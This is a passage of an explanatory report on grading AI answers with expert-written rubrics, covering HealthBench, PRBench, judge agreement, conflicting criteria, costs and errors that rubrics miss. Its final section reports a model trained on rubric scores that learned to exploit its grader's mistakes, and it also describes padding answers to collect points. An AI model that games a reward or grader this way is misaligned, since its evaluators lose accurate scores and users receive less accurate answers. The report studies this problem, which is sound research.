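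- B: "Pack up your desk by 28 February, because from 3 March we work at Mill Street. Drivers will have to find their own parking."
- C: the same as A, but with "28 March" as the packing deadline.

| Summary | Points | Rubric score | F1 against A | BLEU against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| C | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

String matching against A as the reference answer would rank C far above B, but the rubric gives A and B the same score and penalises C heavily.

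The rubric isn't perfect, though. C loses 14 points for a single mistake, because it misses the deadline criterion and also triggers the penalty. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) tell their rubric writers to avoid overlapping criteria for this reason. B never explicitly says that the building has no parking, so a very literal grader might withhold those 4 points and give it 0.80.

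The grader is usually an LLM judge that answers yes or no for one criterion at a time. *KWBench* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that models judge specific claims about a response, such as whether it contains an apology, more accurately than its overall quality. Human graders also seem to benefit from specific criteria. In the simulated medical consultations in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), narrow items written for each case gave more reproducible results than several of the broad ratings.

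### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, and several later tests follow its method. It has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The criteria come from 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations were generated synthetically or came from people trying to make models fail, and that OpenAI selected them for difficulty. A HealthBench score therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot answers ordinary health questions well.

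Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a UK government software library, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. Four positive criteria total 22 points, including 7 for safety monitoring and 6 for addressing her fear. A response loses 8 points for inventing clinical information, so one that met all four criteria but also invented something would score 14/22, or 0.64. A single response can score below 0, but the average over all conversations cannot go below 0.

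OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with 60,896 physician judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports the result as a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would be right on 77% of judgements but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from a rerun of the check on 3,000 cases.

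A score of 0.71 means many errors, but the physicians also disagreed with each other. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained very little of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts might therefore reduce disagreement a little, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

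The check covers only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and these may be easier to grade because they more often name a particular fact.

HealthBench scores also depend on the grader. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini as its default grader. On 250 conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505 with this grader, compared with 0.60 in the original paper. On 250 conversations from the hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in the paper. The smaller samples explain some of the difference, but probably not all of the second gap. Scores from different graders shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

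### Legal, financial and consulting work

PRBench applies the same method to law and finance. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on questions that they or their clients might ask. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, and there are 19,356 criteria in total. The writer places each criterion in one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, then chooses a point value from that level's range. Across all levels, the values run from +10 to −10. A response can lose points, for example, for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

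Akyürek and colleagues tested possible LLM judges on 101 of the tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts (kappa 0.61) about as well as two experts agreed with each other (0.59). The best models of late 2025 scored 0.51 on finance and 0.50 on law.

Adding up points gives partial credit, which may be too generous for work where one mistake makes the result unusable. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks created by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a result passes only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each of ten criteria 90% of the time would pass only 35% of tasks under this rule if its errors were independent. Because every criterion is equally decisive, a report can fail over a missing detail as well as a wrong conclusion.

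*GDPval* (2025) relies mainly on experts who compare two finished pieces of work. The experts can notice problems that no written criterion covers, but they have to read every new response, whereas a model can do the grading once a rubric exists.

### Turning expert preferences into criteria

An expert who prefers one report to another may not have said why, so an LLM judge with a general prompt has to infer the reasons. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts write their requirements into an "evaluation contract", which contains the task, the criteria and their weights, how to check each criterion, and a pass mark. A program checks criteria that have an exact answer, and a jury of language models votes on the others.

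The weights add up to 100. A response earns the weight of every criterion it meets, and it passes if the total reaches the pass mark. The four positive criteria for the memo would have weights of 25, 25, 30 and 20. With a pass mark of 80, a summary could leave out the parking and still pass, but it would fail if it left out the place, the date or the deadline. An expert can use the pass mark to separate what is essential from what is merely useful.

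The researchers tested whether a cheap jury of small models could replace an expensive jury of large ones. Each jury had five open models, and the small models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both juries graded the same work by four AI agents, and they agreed on 84% of criterion decisions on average. The small models split three to two on 31% of decisions, compared with 9% for the large models.

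Many of these differences did not affect the task scores, which were the same with both juries for 70% to 87% of tasks. Both juries also ranked the four agents in the same order, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 15.5 points to 5.9. The small jury cost roughly 3% to 6% as much, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Looram and colleagues collected no human verdicts, so the study can't show which jury was right.

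A criterion can bring back the problem of a single reference answer. In one of their examples, the prompt asked the chatbot to work out a mathematical object in general. But one criterion required an argument about a particular element that the prompt never mentioned, presumably because the expert's own solution used it. A correct answer that used a different method would lose those points.

### When the criteria conflict

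A rubric without weights may not determine which of two responses is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to get to campus. One response describes walking and taking the bus and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
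| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. A wins whenever the first two criteria have more than half the total weight, and equal weights produce a tie. The four criteria don't determine which weighting is right.

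Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to find out what LLM judges do in such cases. They told six open-weight judges which response was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to read the responses. A judge could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The instructions ruled out inventing weights or counting how many criteria each response won.

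All six judges were right on every pair where one response clearly won or the two were equal. But on 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. The researchers then swapped the order of the responses. In the 577 cases where a judge picked the same response in both orders, it always picked the one that won on more criteria, which the instructions had forbidden.

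Those judges ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a related test with reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. Reasoning helped less when the judges had to read the responses and score the criteria themselves. With the same explicit rule, Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 84 of 400 conflicts, Qwen3.8-27B in 31, and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. When the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a winner in 44% of the conflicts, and in 30% of all conflicts it did so without stating the assumption behind its choice.

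The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 pairs of real responses for which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. The model named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, despite an explicit rule against naming one when the criteria conflict. It had applied the rule correctly, but its scores on the criteria differed from the people's and did not conflict.

Pan and colleagues recommend that evaluators state any trade-off they make between criteria, and otherwise leave a comparison undecided when the criteria favor different responses. In a large set of human ratings, one response was at least as good as the other on all four criteria, and better on at least one, in 78% of comparisons. Allowing each criterion any weight between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 2.5%. These additional verdicts differed from the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the first group.

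HealthBench and PRBench assign points in advance, which avoids undecided cases, but the ranking can then depend on those points. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting criteria without a clear rationale and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. PRBench's six levels at least give its writers a common scale. An evaluator could recompute the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights and treat models that swap places as tied.

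### Who writes the criteria, and what they cost

Experts seem to write better criteria than language models do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised judge accuracy by about 27% on one benchmark.

Criteria written by experts still need review. In ProfBench, which covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, reviewers marked 41.4% of the experts' criteria as needing improvement. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a workplace benchmark, 71 experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. After PRBench's own review, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of its criteria. That agreement supports the criteria on the list, but it is weaker evidence that nothing important is missing.

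Good criteria take a long time to write. Each ProfBench task took its author about 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and grading three responses. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $1,000 to $2,000 per prompt. A standard error of 3 points requires 278 prompts, as noted earlier, which would take 2,780 to 5,560 hours. ProfBench tasks call for reports of several pages, though, and a rubric for a memo summary might take only minutes.

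People who build these tests reply that experts write the criteria only once, and grading is cheap. Wang and colleagues estimate that testing a model on ProfBench costs about $12 with o3. To reduce the writing time, *Xpertbench* (2026) has a language model draft the criteria from an expert's reference answer. Experts then refine them and assign weights from 1 to 10. However, criteria drafted from one reference answer may require choices that other good answers don't make.

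*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the best evidence that cheaper models can do the grading. Six inexpensive judge configurations graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same scores. This doesn't conflict with the AsymmetryZero result, because Lin's cheap judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are much stronger than the small models used there.

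Lin also found that, on 12 of the questions, removing the criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed agreement between judges, which was 0.89 instead of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement to 0.63 and raised the scores. Detailed criteria may therefore add little when an exam question has an official answer, but this doesn't show whether they help with open-ended requests like the wifi question.

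### Errors that no criterion mentions

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took o3's answers to health questions and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that about 80% of the errors could change the diagnosis or treatment.

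On HealthBench, introducing an error into an answer most often left its score unchanged. The original answer scored higher than the altered one 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, and 50% would mean the scores contained no information about the error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although clinicians strongly agreed that these errors could affect treatment. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score essentially the same.

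The errors were artificial, and the original answers may also have contained mistakes. But the misses are fairly easy to explain, because criteria worked best when they stated the specific fact the error had changed, and nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. General criteria about accuracy cover more errors but require the grader to rely on its own medical knowledge.

Adding criteria for known types of error helped. A criterion for fabricated evidence caught 90.6% of such errors, but the grader also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. The researchers also tried checking each claim against search results, using answers whose HealthBench scores had not changed. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct. A rubric for medical answers therefore needs a separate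 fact check, and automatic fact-checking still produces too many questionable flags to replace a clinician.

### Padding answers to collect points

The memo rubric is seriously flawed because someone could score 20 out of 20 by pasting in the entire memo, which contains every required fact and no unsupported claim. Longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and they lose no points for the extra text unless a criterion penalises length or irrelevant material.

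HealthBench may have a milder version of this problem, since 39% of its criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern communication quality. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13 on it, while physicians who could use the models of April 2025 scored 0.48. One possible reason is that the unaided answers are shorter and mention fewer of the listed points.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubric scores as the reward for training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. The model learned to exploit the mistakes of its grader, GPT-4o mini, which often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. By the end of the medical training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 65% of the newly earned points, up from 39% at the start.

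A better grader reduced that share to 15–21% in medicine but didn't solve the whole problem. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers improved mostly in completeness and became less accurate, concise and relevant.

Lin's study found no advantage for models that wrote longer answers. In PRBench, some of the longest responses were nearly twice the length of the best ones. These results suggest that padding isn't a large problem when models simply answer the questions. Neither study examined models trained on rubric scores, so the results are less reassuring about those models.

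Some evaluators tell the grader to ignore padding. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells the grader not to reward length, headings or confident wording in themselves. This instruction can't help with the pasted memo, which meets every criterion. A 60-word limit would help if the penalty for exceeding it were large enough.
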